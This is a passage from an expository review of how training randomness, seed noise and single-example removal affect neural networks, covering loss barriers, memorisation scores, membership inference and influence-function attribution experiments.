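Training is extremely sensitive to small changes during an early period called the chaotic phase. At the start of training, a perturbation of 0.01% produced large barriers. So did changing a single weight by a similarly small amount, which is a smaller disturbance than the rounding noise of ordinary hardware. Just 0.5% of the way through training, at about step 125, the same perturbations produced much lower barriers. Halfway through, only very large perturbations, of about 10%, produced any barrier.

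At the start of training, both kinds of perturbation led to high barriers, so the direction of the change hardly mattered. Later, the networks withstood random noise better than the extra-batch perturbation. Removing an example disturbs training through that example's gradient, so the extra-batch perturbation is the better guide to the effect of a removal.

Differences in neuron order do not seem to explain the barriers. The neurons in a layer have no fixed order, and swapping two of them along with their connections leaves the network's output unchanged. Two copies could therefore compute the same function with their neurons in different orders, and mixing their weights would still raise the loss. Kwok and colleagues reordered one copy's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible, but the barriers did not fall. A better matching method might have lowered them, though the same method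 does lower barriers somewhat between networks with different initial weights. The copies' internal responses to the same images also differed more after earlier and larger perturbations, which supports the view that they had learned different functions.

Raising the learning rate more gradually at the start of training made the networks more stable, as did making them wider and shallower. Even together, these changes did not eliminate the barriers caused by perturbations at initialization. The paper contradicts itself on batch size and weight decay (a pull on the weights towards zero). Its main text reports that larger batches improve stability and weight decay reduces it, but an appendix reports the opposite for both.

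Starting from a finished model usually helps too. Kwok and colleagues took a 50-layer network fully trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and continued training it on CIFAR-10. Perturbations of up to 1% produced no measurable barrier, so the copies stayed in the same low-loss region. Surprisingly, the distance between the copies barely depended on the size of the perturbation. After a perturbation of 0.001% near the start of this second stage, they ended 39.4 units apart in weight space, and after one a thousand times larger, they ended 40.4 apart.

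Language models followed the pattern less consistently. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned several checkpoints of BERT, a text model, on five language tasks. On two of the tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the highest barriers. The one-billion-parameter model OLMo also sometimes became less stable with more pretraining. These fine-tuning results average only two runs per setting. Distance and barrier also had little or no correlation in the language models, so weight distance alone would be misleading.

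### When the sensitive phase ends

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, found a similar change in both ResNet-20 and the 16-layer network VGG-16. They perturbed one of two identical CIFAR-10 networks by 10⁻⁷ at various points in training and compared the two later. For VGG-16, a substantial barrier appeared only if they made the perturbation before about step 2,500 and the comparison after it. For ResNet-20, the change came between steps 100 and 500, which agrees reasonably well with Kwok and colleagues.

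Zhou and colleagues also tracked the empirical neural tangent kernel, a table with an entry for every pair of images. Each entry is the product of the gradients of the network's outputs on the two images, so it measures how strongly a training step on one image changes the output on the other. The kernel changed rapidly early in training and much more slowly afterwards. The effect of a training image on other predictions therefore changes quickly at the start, and can depend on when the image comes up.

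This could make some examples' effects noisier than others' by chance. Suppose an experimenter removes an image by setting its weight in the loss to zero, which leaves all the other batches unchanged. The runs with and without the image are then identical until the first batch that contains it. With 391 steps in an epoch, about a third of the images come up before step 125, when ResNet-20 is most sensitive. The rest first come up when a small change is less likely to produce a different network. The measured effect of an image may therefore depend partly on its place in the first shuffle. None of these experiments tested this directly.

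One result from Summers and Dinneen seems to contradict the idea of a short sensitive phase. They trained networks identically at first, then let the randomness differ. Even after 50 identical epochs out of 500, the final accuracies varied nearly as much as if the runs had differed from the start. They concluded that the beginning of training is not especially sensitive.

Both results can be right because the experiments differed in two ways. Kwok and colleagues perturbed the weights once, while Summers and Dinneen's networks received different random inputs at every step for the remaining 450 epochs. Many small disturbances can add up even if a single one would fade. Summers and Dinneen also measured the spread of accuracy rather than barriers, and two networks with no barrier between them can still label individual images differently. By the end of the chaotic phase, it is therefore roughly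 determined which low-loss region a network will end up in, but many of its individual predictions are still undetermined.

Actually removing a training example partly resembles both designs. If the other batches stay the same, the missing example disturbs training once per epoch until the end. If removing it reshuffles the batches, nearly every step differs, much as with a new seed for the data order.

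### Whether "chaos" is the right word

In a chaotic system, nearby trajectories separate exponentially on average, and the average growth rate, called the Lyapunov exponent, stays positive however long the system runs. Neural-network training cannot strictly meet that definition because it stops, usually after the learning rate has fallen close to zero. The exponent can still be positive over a finite stretch of training, and whether it is seems to depend heavily on the learning rate.

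Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, measured the distance between perturbed copies of a tiny network as they trained. The network had 83 trainable parameters and learned to tell three species of iris apart from 120 examples. Every step used the whole training set, so there was no batch noise. At a learning rate of 0.01, the distance rose and fell irregularly and then drifted upwards, with no exponential growth. Shrinking the initial perturbation from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹⁴ did not keep the copies together.

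At a learning rate of 1, many of the runs had an exponential phase. The average exponent was about 0.33 per step, a rate at which a difference of 10⁻⁸ would grow to 1 in about 56 steps. That average excludes roughly a tenth of the starting points, including those where an exponential curve fitted badly, so it describes only the cases that looked chaotic. A larger network of about 50,000 weights, trained on 5,000 MNIST digits, also had an exponential phase at intermediate learning rates.

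Kwok and colleagues found no exponential growth in either distance or barriers over the course of training, contrary to what the simple formula suggests. The exponential phase may have been too short to notice. In the worked example it lasts a few hundred steps, which would be barely visible on a 25,000-step curve. Their curves for different perturbation sizes were nearly indistinguishable, which is what we would expect if the differences had grown quickly and then levelled off. But a linear formula does not guarantee exponential growth when the curvature changes, and Kwok and colleagues leave the cause open.

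"Chaotic transient" is probably a better description than "chaos". *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) uses the term for an exponential phase that lasted until about epoch 30 in one example. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) found that its networks trained fastest at learning rates where nearly all the local Lyapunov exponents were positive. If this holds more widely, a learning rate low enough to avoid the exponential phase would slow training. It might not stop networks from drifting apart either, since the iris networks did so without exponential growth.

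The one-bit experiments show that in many networks, the final difference mostly does not reflect the size and content of the initial change. For attribution, this matters more than the exact growth law.

### What a same-seed removal measures

Removing one training example can change the final network as much as changing the random seed, even when the runs with and without the example use the same seed. The measured change in a prediction then combines the effect of not learning from that example with the kind of arbitrary change that any small disturbance to training can cause.

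A shared seed seems to help little after long training. In Jordan's long runs, disagreement was 5.19% with different seeds and 5.14% with the same seed and one altered weight, a relative drop of about 1%. If removing an example disturbs training at least as much as altering that weight, pairing the seeds would remove almost none of the noise. Pairing would remove perhaps 12% to 18% of the disagreement in short training runs, and about half in Summers and Dinneen's small MNIST network.

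A control would show how much of a measured effect could be accidental. Besides the runs with and without the example, the experimenter would train more runs that keep it. At each step where removing the example would have changed the update, the experimenter would instead change the update by the same amount in a random direction. These runs would show how far the prediction moves when training is disturbed but no information is missing.

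In the earlier invented example, removing the armchair image with seed 1 raised the loss on the misread cat by 0.39. Suppose that 20 control runs with the same seed and the image still in the training set moved that loss up or down by 0.3 on average. The investigator would then have no good reason to attribute the 0.39 change to the image. If the controls moved the loss by only 0.02, the same change would be strong evidence that the image mattered.

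Experimenters cannot isolate the example's contribution by subtracting a control run from the removal run, because each disturbance leads training to a different network. The control gives the typical size of the accidental part, but not its value in a particular run. When the accidental part is large, estimating the example's contribution still requires averaging over many runs.

None of the removal experiments described so far reports such a control. Jordan's comparison comes closest, since it compares a tiny disturbance and a changed first batch with a completely new seed, but it has no runs with an example removed. K and Søgaard, and Nguyen and colleagues, did remove examples, but they compared the results with variation between seeds. That comparison shows whether an effect is repeatable across seeds, but not whether removing an example under one fixed seed did anything that an equally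 small and meaningless change would not have done.

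## Memorised examples whose removal is visible above the seed noise

For some training examples, a few dozen runs are enough to show a clear effect, because the network gets the example right when it has trained on it and usually gets it wrong otherwise. Feldman proposed a way to measure this in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). The memorisation score of training example i, with input x_i and recorded label y_i, is

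mem(i) = Pr[h(x_i) = y_i after training on D] − Pr[h(x_i) = y_i after training on D∖i],

where h is the trained network and both probabilities are over the randomness of training. This is an expected leave-one-out effect whose output f is 1 if the network gives the example its recorded label and 0 if it does not. Even averaged over seeds, the score can come close to 1.

Suppose a network labels a training image correctly in 90% of runs that include the image and in 20% of runs that leave it out. The score is 0.7. With 20 runs in each arm, its standard error is

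√(0.9 × 0.1/20 + 0.2 × 0.8/20) ≈ 0.11,

so the effect is more than six standard errors from zero. Even one pair of runs would probably reveal it. If the two runs are unrelated, there is a 72% chance that only the run with the image gets it right, and a 2% chance of the reverse. An effect of 0.001 with the same variance would take about 10 million runs per arm to measure equally well.

### How common high scores are

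Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained each network on a random 70% of the data so that they did not have to retrain separately for each image. About 70% of the networks are then trained on any given image and 30% are not, so the same networks can be used to compare training with and without each image. They trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, and 2,000 for ImageNet. With 4,000 networks, the standard error of a score is at most about 0.017.

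About 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more, and 18,099 of CIFAR-100's 50,000 scored above 0.25. High scores were much rarer in MNIST. The memorised images also helped test accuracy, which fell by 3.4 points when that 32% of ImageNet was removed and by 2.6 points when the same number of random images was removed.

The shares above probably overstate how many images have a large effect when they alone are removed from the full dataset. Feldman and Zhang describe their estimates as essentially as accurate as true leave-one-out effects, but using random subsets measures a slightly different effect. If a rare training image has exactly one near-twin, removing it from the full dataset should change very little. The twin is missing from 30% of the random subsets, however, so each of the two could score about 0.3 and count as memorised.

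### Why rare and mislabelled examples have large effects

An example can have a score near 1, even though it has only 1/N of the weight in the average loss, because these networks train for many epochs, until they fit nearly all of their training data. Once a network labels the common images correctly, their gradients become small. An image that it still gets wrong keeps a large gradient, which keeps changing the weights each epoch until the network gives the image its recorded label.

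If the image is typical, the network would have learned that label from the rest of the data anyway, and the score is near 0. If the image is the only one of its kind, the network has no other example to learn the label from. A mislabelled image is a more extreme case, because the network learns a different answer from the other images. If a bee labelled "beetle" is left out of training, the network will almost never call that bee a beetle. The images that Feldman and Zhang show fit this account. Those with scores near 0 include clearly typical ones, and those with scores near 1 are atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled.

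Feldman's theory is that a network needs to memorise both mistakes and rare cases to reach the best accuracy. Many real datasets have a long tail of rare cases, and the training data alone may not show whether a lone odd image is a mistake or the only example of something that will turn up again in the test set.

If the theory is right, memorising a rare image should help a model label a test image of the same rare kind. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class. The training image had to have a memorisation score of at least 0.25, and including it in training had to raise the probability of labelling the test image correctly by at least 0.15.

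| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images in those pairs | Share of test set | Test images with only one such training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

When the effect was above 0.4, the training and test images were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same set of photographs. Pairs with a weaker effect looked very similar but mostly came from different sets. Most of the test images depended on a single training image, as one would expect, since a second, similar training image would have reduced the effect of removing the first.

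Chance cannot explain these pairs. On CIFAR-100, an effect of 0.15 is at least eight standard errors from zero, so even a search through millions of pairs should produce almost no false ones. Feldman and Zhang selected pairs twice, using separate groups of 2,000 networks, and about 82% of each selection appeared in the other. They also removed all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs and retrained 100 times. Accuracy on the 888 test images in those pairs fell from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all the drop in overall accuracy.

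Feldman and Zhang also tried a faster version of the experiment, which failed. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its internal representation of each image, and retrained only the last layer on the random subsets. This was 720 times faster, but only 38 images scored above 0.25. The frozen layers had already learned from every image, so removing an image from the last layer's training removed very little of its influence.

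### Removing one person's record

Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, asked how often removing one person's record changes a model's decision about somebody else. They define the leave-one-out unfairness that person x experiences as

max over i and k of |Pr[h_D(x) = k] − Pr[h_{D∖i}(x) = k]|,

where h_D is a network trained on D. This is the largest change that removing any one record i can make to the probability of any decision k.

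The main experiments held the seeds fixed. All networks for a dataset had the same initial weights and used deterministic arithmetic, so each probability was either 0 or 1. The experiments compared a baseline network with 100 others, each trained without one randomly chosen record, and counted a person as affected if any of the 100 removals changed the prediction.

By this measure, removals affected about 7% of people in a German credit dataset and 10% in a US census dataset used to predict income. For a network that judged whether two photographs showed the same person, the figure was about 77%, from only 50 removals. Every training run for that network used new random pairs of photographs, so the randomness was not fully fixed. An appendix to *Leave-one-out Unfairness* reports a rerun with a fixed set of pairs and 25 removals. The figure was still 69%, although accuracy was 76% rather than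 87%.

Removing one record from the census training data changed 603 predictions, about 2% of the total. The record described a 39-year-old man who worked in a service job and had left school after 11th grade. One changed prediction was for a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a degree. The network predicted with 0.87 confidence that she earned more than $50,000 when the man's record was in the training set, and predicted that she did not when it was removed.

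A changed prediction for one person after another's record is removed does not show that the network had learned about the first person from that record. To compare removals with changes of seed, Black and Fredrikson also trained on the full data with 100 different seeds. New seeds changed predictions for more examples than removals did in the credit data and a set of clothing images, and for fewer in the census data and a set of brain recordings. They judged the two effects similar overall, as expected if removing a record mainly acts as a small disturbance that training amplifies.

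In the census data, some people's predictions also seem to be easy to change. One removal changed 2% of predictions, but all 100 removals together changed predictions for only about 10% of people. If the other removals had comparable effects, they must have changed many of the same predictions. Far fewer predictions changed in linear models, where training does not amplify small differences. The exception was the photograph task, which is unsuited to a linear model.

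Attribution must distinguish effects that remain after averaging over seeds from effects specific to one seed. The effects in Feldman and Zhang's pairs remain after averaging over thousands of networks, while the changes Black and Fredrikson found are per-seed effects that might average out to nothing. An applicant refused a loan may not care about the difference, since a decision that depends on a stranger's record is arbitrary whether or not the network learned anything from that record.

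### Language models

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted the memorisation score to text by measuring the share of a document's tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model predicts correctly. They decided against training just two models on data that differ by one document, because the noise in a single run is too large.

Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each of three text collections, each model on a random quarter of about two million documents. They scored each text by how much more accurately models predicted its tokens if they had trained on it. Unusual texts scored highest. A news report written entirely in capitals scored 0.65, meaning accuracy was 65 percentage points higher for models that had trained on it. Stock-option notices written from a template scored about 0.04, because near-copies of each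 notice stayed in the training data when that notice was left out.

For most validation documents that Zhang and colleagues examined, no single training document had more than a slight influence. The largest effects came from near-copies. Training on one news story raised accuracy on an identical validation text by 38 points, while training on a report of a hockey game raised accuracy on a slightly reworded report of the same game by only 7.

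These models trained for 60 epochs, which gave them many chances to memorise, whereas large language models often see most of their text only once. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights to test whether an attacker could tell if a particular document had been in the training data. The attacker compares the model's loss on the document with the losses of 128 reference models, some trained with the document and some without.

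The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a random training document gets a higher score from the attack than a random document from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5. After one epoch, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70, depending on the model. If the losses with and without a document followed bell curves of equal width, and the gap between them were the same for every document, these figures would correspond to a gap of about 0.17 to 0.74 standard deviations. So even a document's effect on the model's loss on that same document, where one would expect the effect to be largest, is typically smaller than the variation between runs. (That variation includes changes in the rest of the training data as well as the seed.)

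Repetition makes documents easier to detect. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-weight model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the attack's AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. Some documents were also detectable after a single epoch. Of the 1,000 documents that the attack on one model flagged most strongly, 713 had been in its training data, compared with about 500 expected by chance. But for many other documents, the attack's prediction could change with a new seed.

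In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) followed the effect of one text through training. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights, using eight seeds. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of the 256 sequences in the batch with one containing a short passage about a real person, a passage about an invented person, or random characters. Runs with the same seed were identical until that step.

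Fifty steps later, models that had seen one of the two prose passages predicted it better than models that had seen the other. The advantage appeared with all eight seeds and was about 0.04 nats per token, which means they gave the correct token about 4% higher probability on average. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect an advantage for either passage, though for one passage the test could have missed an effect of the original size.

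The disturbance to the weights lasted much longer. At the end of training, the distance between the altered models and their unaltered counterparts was 44% of the distance between models with different seeds, and random characters moved the weights about as far as prose did. But the loss barrier between altered and unaltered models was only 3% of the barrier between seeds, so the altered models stayed close to the same low-loss region. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that networks are most easily diverted at the very start of training.

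Speck and Shepard's design also provides something close to the control that earlier removal experiments lacked. At the end of training, one group of altered models differed from their unaltered counterparts by 0.052 nats on a passage they had never seen, and the difference again appeared in all eight seeds. Speck and Shepard attribute this to drift common to all the altered runs. A simple comparison with and without the new sequence could therefore have produced a statistically significant effect unrelated to learning the passage. But the study covers only one model size and one early insertion point. Hayes and colleagues found that documents seen later in training are easier to detect, so a passage inserted near the end might still have had a visible effect.

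### How far the rule holds

For an arbitrary pair of training and test examples, the evidence supports the rule that the training example's effect is below the noise. CIFAR-100 has five million pairs of training and test images from the same class, and only about one in 5,000 passed Feldman and Zhang's threshold. Most of those effects would still be hard to see in a single comparison. When an output is either right or wrong and the runs are otherwise unrelated, Nguyen and colleagues' criterion counts an effect as noisy unless it reaches about 0.5. More than 80% of the pairs that passed Feldman and Zhang's threshold had effects below 0.4.

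Removing one training example usually changes a prediction less than changing the random seed does. The exceptions are a network's prediction on a rare or mislabelled example that it has trained on many times, when that example is removed, and its prediction on a test example with one close match in the training data, when that match is removed. Someone investigating a puzzling prediction should therefore look for near-copies in the training data first. If there is exactly one, retraining without it a few dozen times may show whether it caused the prediction.

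Feldman and Zhang counted only helpful effects within a class, so their figures do not show how often a single training image causes an error, as the dog in the armchair may have done for the cat. A mislabelled near-duplicate of the cat image could plausibly cause such an error, but a correctly labelled dog that shares only an armchair with the cat is much less likely to.

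## Averaging single removals over many seeds

For most pairs of training and test examples, one retraining cannot separate the effect of a removal from seed noise, but averaging over enough retrainings can. Mlodozeniec and colleagues defend leave-one-out retraining on this basis, calling it "not broken, just noisy". Earlier researchers had found correlations near zero between influence functions' predictions and the results of retraining, and had counted this against influence functions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute the low correlations to noise in the retraining.

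Part of this claim follows from the law of large numbers, since the average over enough runs converges on the expected leave-one-out effect, whatever its size. Evidence is still needed to show whether attribution methods predict that effect well and how many runs it takes to find out.

### The distribution of outputs as the target

Like Nguyen and colleagues, Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat a trained network as a random draw from a distribution determined by the dataset and the training procedure. Any output f of the network therefore also has a distribution. If P is the distribution of f across seeds when training includes example z, and Q is the distribution when it does not, the attribution target is the change from P to Q. The expected leave-one-out effect is one feature of that change, the difference between the two means. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prefer this target to one that fixes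 the seed, because removing an example can lead training to a quite different network even when the seed stays the same.

To predict Q without retraining, they use unrolled differentiation, which tracks how a small change in one example's weight would carry through every step of a training run. Let u(t) be the rate at which the network's weights at step t would change as z's weight in the loss falls from 1 towards 0. Then

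u(t+1) = (I − ηH) u(t) + (η/B) ∇L(z, θ(t)),

where B is the batch size and the last term appears only at steps whose batch contains z. The matrix I − ηH is the one that makes two nearby runs converge or separate. At the end of training, u gives a predicted shift in the weights, and hence in the output. Repeating this for many trained networks gives a predicted sample from Q.

They then prove a link to influence functions. If the learning rate shrinks in a suitable way, training settles at a local minimum, and some further conditions hold, u approaches the influence-function formula evaluated at that minimum, plus a part that points along flat directions of the loss. The minimum need not be unique. In a test on a small network, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 90% late in training, and the part along flat directions hardly affected the outputs.

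This changes what it means for an influence function to be accurate. The function slightly adjusts each trained network, and it is accurate if the adjusted networks, as a collection, resemble a collection retrained without z. It can meet this standard even if it mispredicts the network that one particular seed would produce.

Removing z could also change the average output without moving any minimum, by changing how often training reaches each one. Suppose half of all seeds lead to networks with an output of 0 and half to networks with an output of 1, and removing z changes the split to 49% and 51%. The expected output rises by 0.01, but if the minima haven't moved, the influence function at each of them predicts no change. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a second theoretical argument for influence functions, which rules out this case by assuming that z's loss is the same at all the lowest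 points of the loss surface, so that removing z favours none of them. A tiny disturbance early in training can decide which region a network ends up in, so a removal could plausibly change those odds, but only retraining would show whether it does.

### Four removals and 500 seeds

Their leave-one-out experiment uses UCI Concrete, a public dataset for predicting the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age. The network has three hidden layers of 128 units and trains for 580 steps in batches of 32, whether or not an example is removed. They trained it 500 times on the full data and 500 times without each of four examples, about 2,500 runs, and recorded each run's predicted strength for the same test input. The runs with and without an example used independent seeds, so they were not paired.

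The predicted and actual outputs of individual runs had a correlation close to 0. The outputs varied widely across seeds, and their distributions looked almost the same for all four removals. The mean outputs differed very slightly between removals, and the correlation between predicted and actual means approached 90% as the number of seeds rose into the hundreds.

The near-zero figure is unsurprising given the design. Each prediction is the output of one full-data network plus a very small shift, and it is compared with a retrained network that has an unrelated seed. Almost all the variation in the two sets of outputs is therefore independent seed noise. Averaging solves this on the prediction side because all four predicted means start from the same 500 full-data networks, so they differ only in the average predicted shift, which is the quantity under test.

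The two correlations are also compatible with each other. The attenuation formula of Vary and colleagues implies that, at a noise-to-signal ratio of 117, a perfect method would have a correlation of about 0.09 with one seed per removal and 0.90 with 500.

The experiment is weak evidence that the method succeeds, because the 90% is a correlation over only four points. If predicted and actual means were unrelated and followed bell curves, the correlation over four points would be equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, so it would be 0.9 or higher one time in 20. More seeds would make each of the four means more precise but would not add more points. If Mlodozeniec and colleagues chose the four examples for their large effects, typical examples would also need more seeds than these did. The same experiment with 50 removals and several test inputs would be much more convincing, and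 it is feasible for a network this small.

The "just noisy" view is harder to defend for K and Søgaard's letter images, where averaging over 20 models barely helped and the correlation was only 0.007. If that correlation is real and the noise is independent, the noise in a single measurement has about 2,800 times the variance of the true effects, and each group would need about 2,800 models for the correlation to reach 0.5. Nobody has trained that many, so the effects on that dataset may be extremely noisy or practically zero, though the difference doesn't matter for most purposes.

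### The number of runs an average needs

Suppose an experimenter trains R networks with an example and R without it, pairs them by seed, and averages the R differences. Let σ² be the seed variance, assumed equal on both sides, and let r be the correlation between the outputs of paired runs. The covariance of paired runs is then rσ², so one difference has variance 2σ²(1 − r). If different seeds give independent differences, the average of R of them has variance

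2σ²(1 − r)/R.

The standard error is the square root of this. For it to be as small as the effect δ itself, the experimenter needs

R = 2σ²(1 − r)/δ².

Suppose a loss has a standard deviation of σ = 0.1 across seeds, and removing one training example changes its mean by δ = 0.001.

| Correlation between paired runs | Runs per arm for a standard error of 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 0 (unpaired) | 20,000 |
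| 0.5 | 10,000 |
| 0.9 | 2,000 |
| 0.99 | 200 |
| 0.999 | 20 |

If one run takes a minute, the unpaired experiment takes four weeks of computing for a single example, and the paired experiment with r = 0.99 takes under seven hours. At these run counts the standard error equals the effect, so the measured average has the right sign only about 84% of the time. Reducing the standard error to a third of the effect takes nine times as many runs, which is 180,000 per arm unpaired and 1,800 per arm at r = 0.99.

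Pairing runs by seed reduces the number of runs needed without changing the difference in means that the experiment estimates. The size of the reduction depends on how much of a seed's effect on the output stays the same when the example is removed. We can treat the output as the sum of a part that the seed determines in the same way with or without the example, and a part that differs once the two runs diverge. Only the first part cancels in the difference, and its share of the variance is the correlation r. As the runs diverge, variance moves from the first part to the second, and r falls. For r to be 0.99 in the example above, the second part must have a standard deviation of only 0.01, a tenth of σ.

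Larger image classifiers fall far short of this. When an output is scored as right or wrong, 1 − r is roughly the disagreement rate between same-seed runs divided by the rate between different-seed runs. By that measure, r was about 0.01 in Jordan's long runs with one altered weight, which would reduce the 20,000 runs only to 19,800. For Summers and Dinneen's small MNIST network, r was about 0.46 after a one-bit change, which would reduce the number to about 10,700.

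The formula also shows why Mlodozeniec and colleagues did not need to pair their runs. With 500 unpaired runs per arm, the standard error is about 6% of the seed standard deviation σ. That is small enough when the dataset has only about a thousand examples and each accounts for a noticeable share of the loss, but it is too large to detect the effect in the table, which is 1% of σ.

### Fifty removals from a language model's training data

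The largest paired experiment on single removals is in *LoRIF*, where the experimenters removed 50 of GPT2-small's 1,024 training sequences one at a time, with 50 seeds. The sequences came from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the experimenters picked the 50 to remove at random before computing any attribution scores. Each seed needed one run on the full data and 50 with a removal, for a total of 2,550 runs. The experiment was meant to compare the paper's own attribution method, also called LoRIF, with an earlier one called LoGRA. LoRIF compresses the gradients that influence functions need to save storage.

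They took unusual care to keep paired runs together. Besides matching the starting weights and the batches within each seed, the experimenters turned dropout off and used deterministic arithmetic. Deleting a sequence cut its own batch from eight sequences to seven without shifting the later ones. (If the loss is an average over the batch, as is usual, the other seven sequences each count for 14% more at that step. Setting the removed sequence's weight to zero would avoid this. But its companions change from seed to seed, so the side effect should mostly average out.)

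The measured effect of a removal on a test text is the change in loss, averaged over the 50 seeds. The predicted effect is a method's score, averaged over the 50 networks trained on all the examples. For each of 487 test texts, the experimenters ranked the 50 removals by measured effect and by predicted effect and computed the rank correlation. The correlation averaged 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA.

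This comparison doesn't need the full-data runs for the measured results, because subtracting the same average full-data loss from all 50 results for a test text cannot change their order. Pairing the removal runs with each other by seed does help, because a seed that gives a high loss on some text probably does so in all 50 removal runs, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The full-data networks are still needed to compute the scores.

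The published 95% intervals are narrow (0.385 to 0.408 for LoRIF and 0.353 to 0.377 for LoGRA), but they account only for the choice of test texts. All 487 texts share the same 2,550 runs and the same 50 removed sequences, and a different 50 sequences could move both averages by more than the intervals suggest. The averages are still too high to be chance. With 50 removals, the rank correlation between unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Even if every test text gave the same ranking, and so counted as a single text, LoRIF's average of 0.397 would be 2.8 standard deviations from zero.

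It is less clear what the methods detected. Some sequences may help the model on nearly any Wikipedia text, and a method that detected only these could do well without connecting particular training texts to particular test texts. One could check this by comparing the scores for one test text with the measured effects on another. If the correlation stayed near 0.4, the methods would be detecting general usefulness.

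The paper does not specify whether the runs start from pretrained weights. It says that runs with the same seed "share initialization", which fits either possibility. For another test in the paper, the experimenters trained GPT2-small from scratch, which suggests random weights here too. But the training settings suggest pretrained weights. Three epochs in batches of eight come to 384 steps, and the learning rate was 0.00003, which is typical of fine-tuning. A randomly initialised model would have learned very little in such a run.

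The starting weights affect how far the result extends. If the runs start from pretrained weights, all 50 seeds begin at the same point and differ only in data order, so the seed noise covers only the last stage of the model's training. If they start from random weights, the seeds vary more, but the networks stay close to where they began. In both cases training is short and gentle, so paired runs have little chance to diverge, and r is probably much higher than in a full-length run from scratch. Fifty seeds may have been enough for that reason, and a model trained for 100,000 steps could need far more.

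*LoRIF* does not report the spread of effects across seeds, so readers cannot calculate r or tell whether scores near 0.4 reflect imperfect methods or leftover noise in the measured effects. The experimenters could find out without any new training by splitting the 50 seeds into two halves and correlating the two sets of average effects. If that correlation were 0.3, the averages over all 50 seeds would have a reliability of 2 × 0.3/(1 + 0.3) = 0.46, and a perfect method would score about √0.46 = 0.68, so 0.397 would look fairly good. If the correlation were 0.95, a perfect method would score about 0.99, and 0.397 would look poor.

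### Two removals with the same mean

Averaging over seeds estimates the expected effect of a removal but doesn't show how the effect varies between runs. Panda and colleagues give an example in which removing one training example raises a model's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points in every run, while removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and does nothing in the rest. Both removals have an expected effect of 0.1 points.

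Someone who will retrain once and wants a guaranteed gain should remove the first example, since removing the second will probably do nothing. A team that trains 20 networks and keeps the best should remove the second, because there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 will gain the full point. If only average accuracy over many future runs matters, the two removals are equivalent and the mean is the right summary.

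Their own definition of influence, which asks how easily an observer could tell from a model's output whether training had included the example, keeps these cases apart. The observer can make two kinds of error: a false alarm, which is guessing that the example was absent when training included it, and a miss, which is the reverse. Being stricter about one kind of error means accepting more of the other. For each false-alarm rate α, the trade-off function gives the lowest possible miss rate β:

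T(P, Q)(α) = the smallest β of any test whose false-alarm rate is at most α.

Suppose that accuracy also varies between seeds, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, about what Jordan measured on CIFAR-10. The table gives the chance that the best test detects each of the two removals from one run.

| False-alarm rate | Gain of 0.1 points in every run | Gain of 1 point in a tenth of runs |
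|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5% | 16.4% | 14.5% |
| 50% | 74.8% | 55.0% |

A strict observer detects the rare, large gain more often, because accuracy almost never rises a full point above normal by chance. A lenient observer detects the small, constant gain more often. The two curves cross, so neither example is more influential in every respect. Panda and colleagues conclude that when training is random, no single ranking of influence holds for every purpose.

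### How f-INE restores a single ranking

A ranking becomes possible if every trade-off curve has the same shape. When P and Q are equivalent to two bell curves of equal width whose centres lie μ standard deviations apart, the whole curve depends on μ:

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. The formula gives the same μ at every false-alarm rate, so one number describes the example and its sign gives the direction of the effect. The constant gain in the table has μ = 0.67 throughout. For the occasional gain, the formula gives 1.8 at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 0.6 at 5% and 0.1 at 50%, so no single μ describes it.

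Panda and colleagues argue that real training nearly always produces the bell-curve shape. They borrow a theorem from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a program's output can reveal about any one person's data. Training consists of many steps, each of which reveals a little about whether the example was present. Evidence from separate steps combines as

μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ_k²),

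and when there are many nearly identical steps, the combined trade-off curve approaches the bell-curve form, much as a sum of many small random numbers approaches a bell curve. Ten thousand steps with μ = 0.001 each would give a total of 0.1.

The whole argument depends on the assumption that training consists of many similar steps, which fits poorly with what is known about training. For the most part, only early steps can determine which low-loss region a network ends up in. If removing an example occasionally sends training to a different region, we would expect a rare, large effect, and the curve need not be bell-shaped. The assumption therefore restores the ranking by excluding cases like the second removal, which was the reason for giving up on the mean.

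The combination rule describes an observer who has the evidence from every training step. Someone who sees only the finished network has less evidence, so the rule gives an upper limit on how easily they could detect the removal. The real curve may not have a bell-curve shape, even though the limit does.

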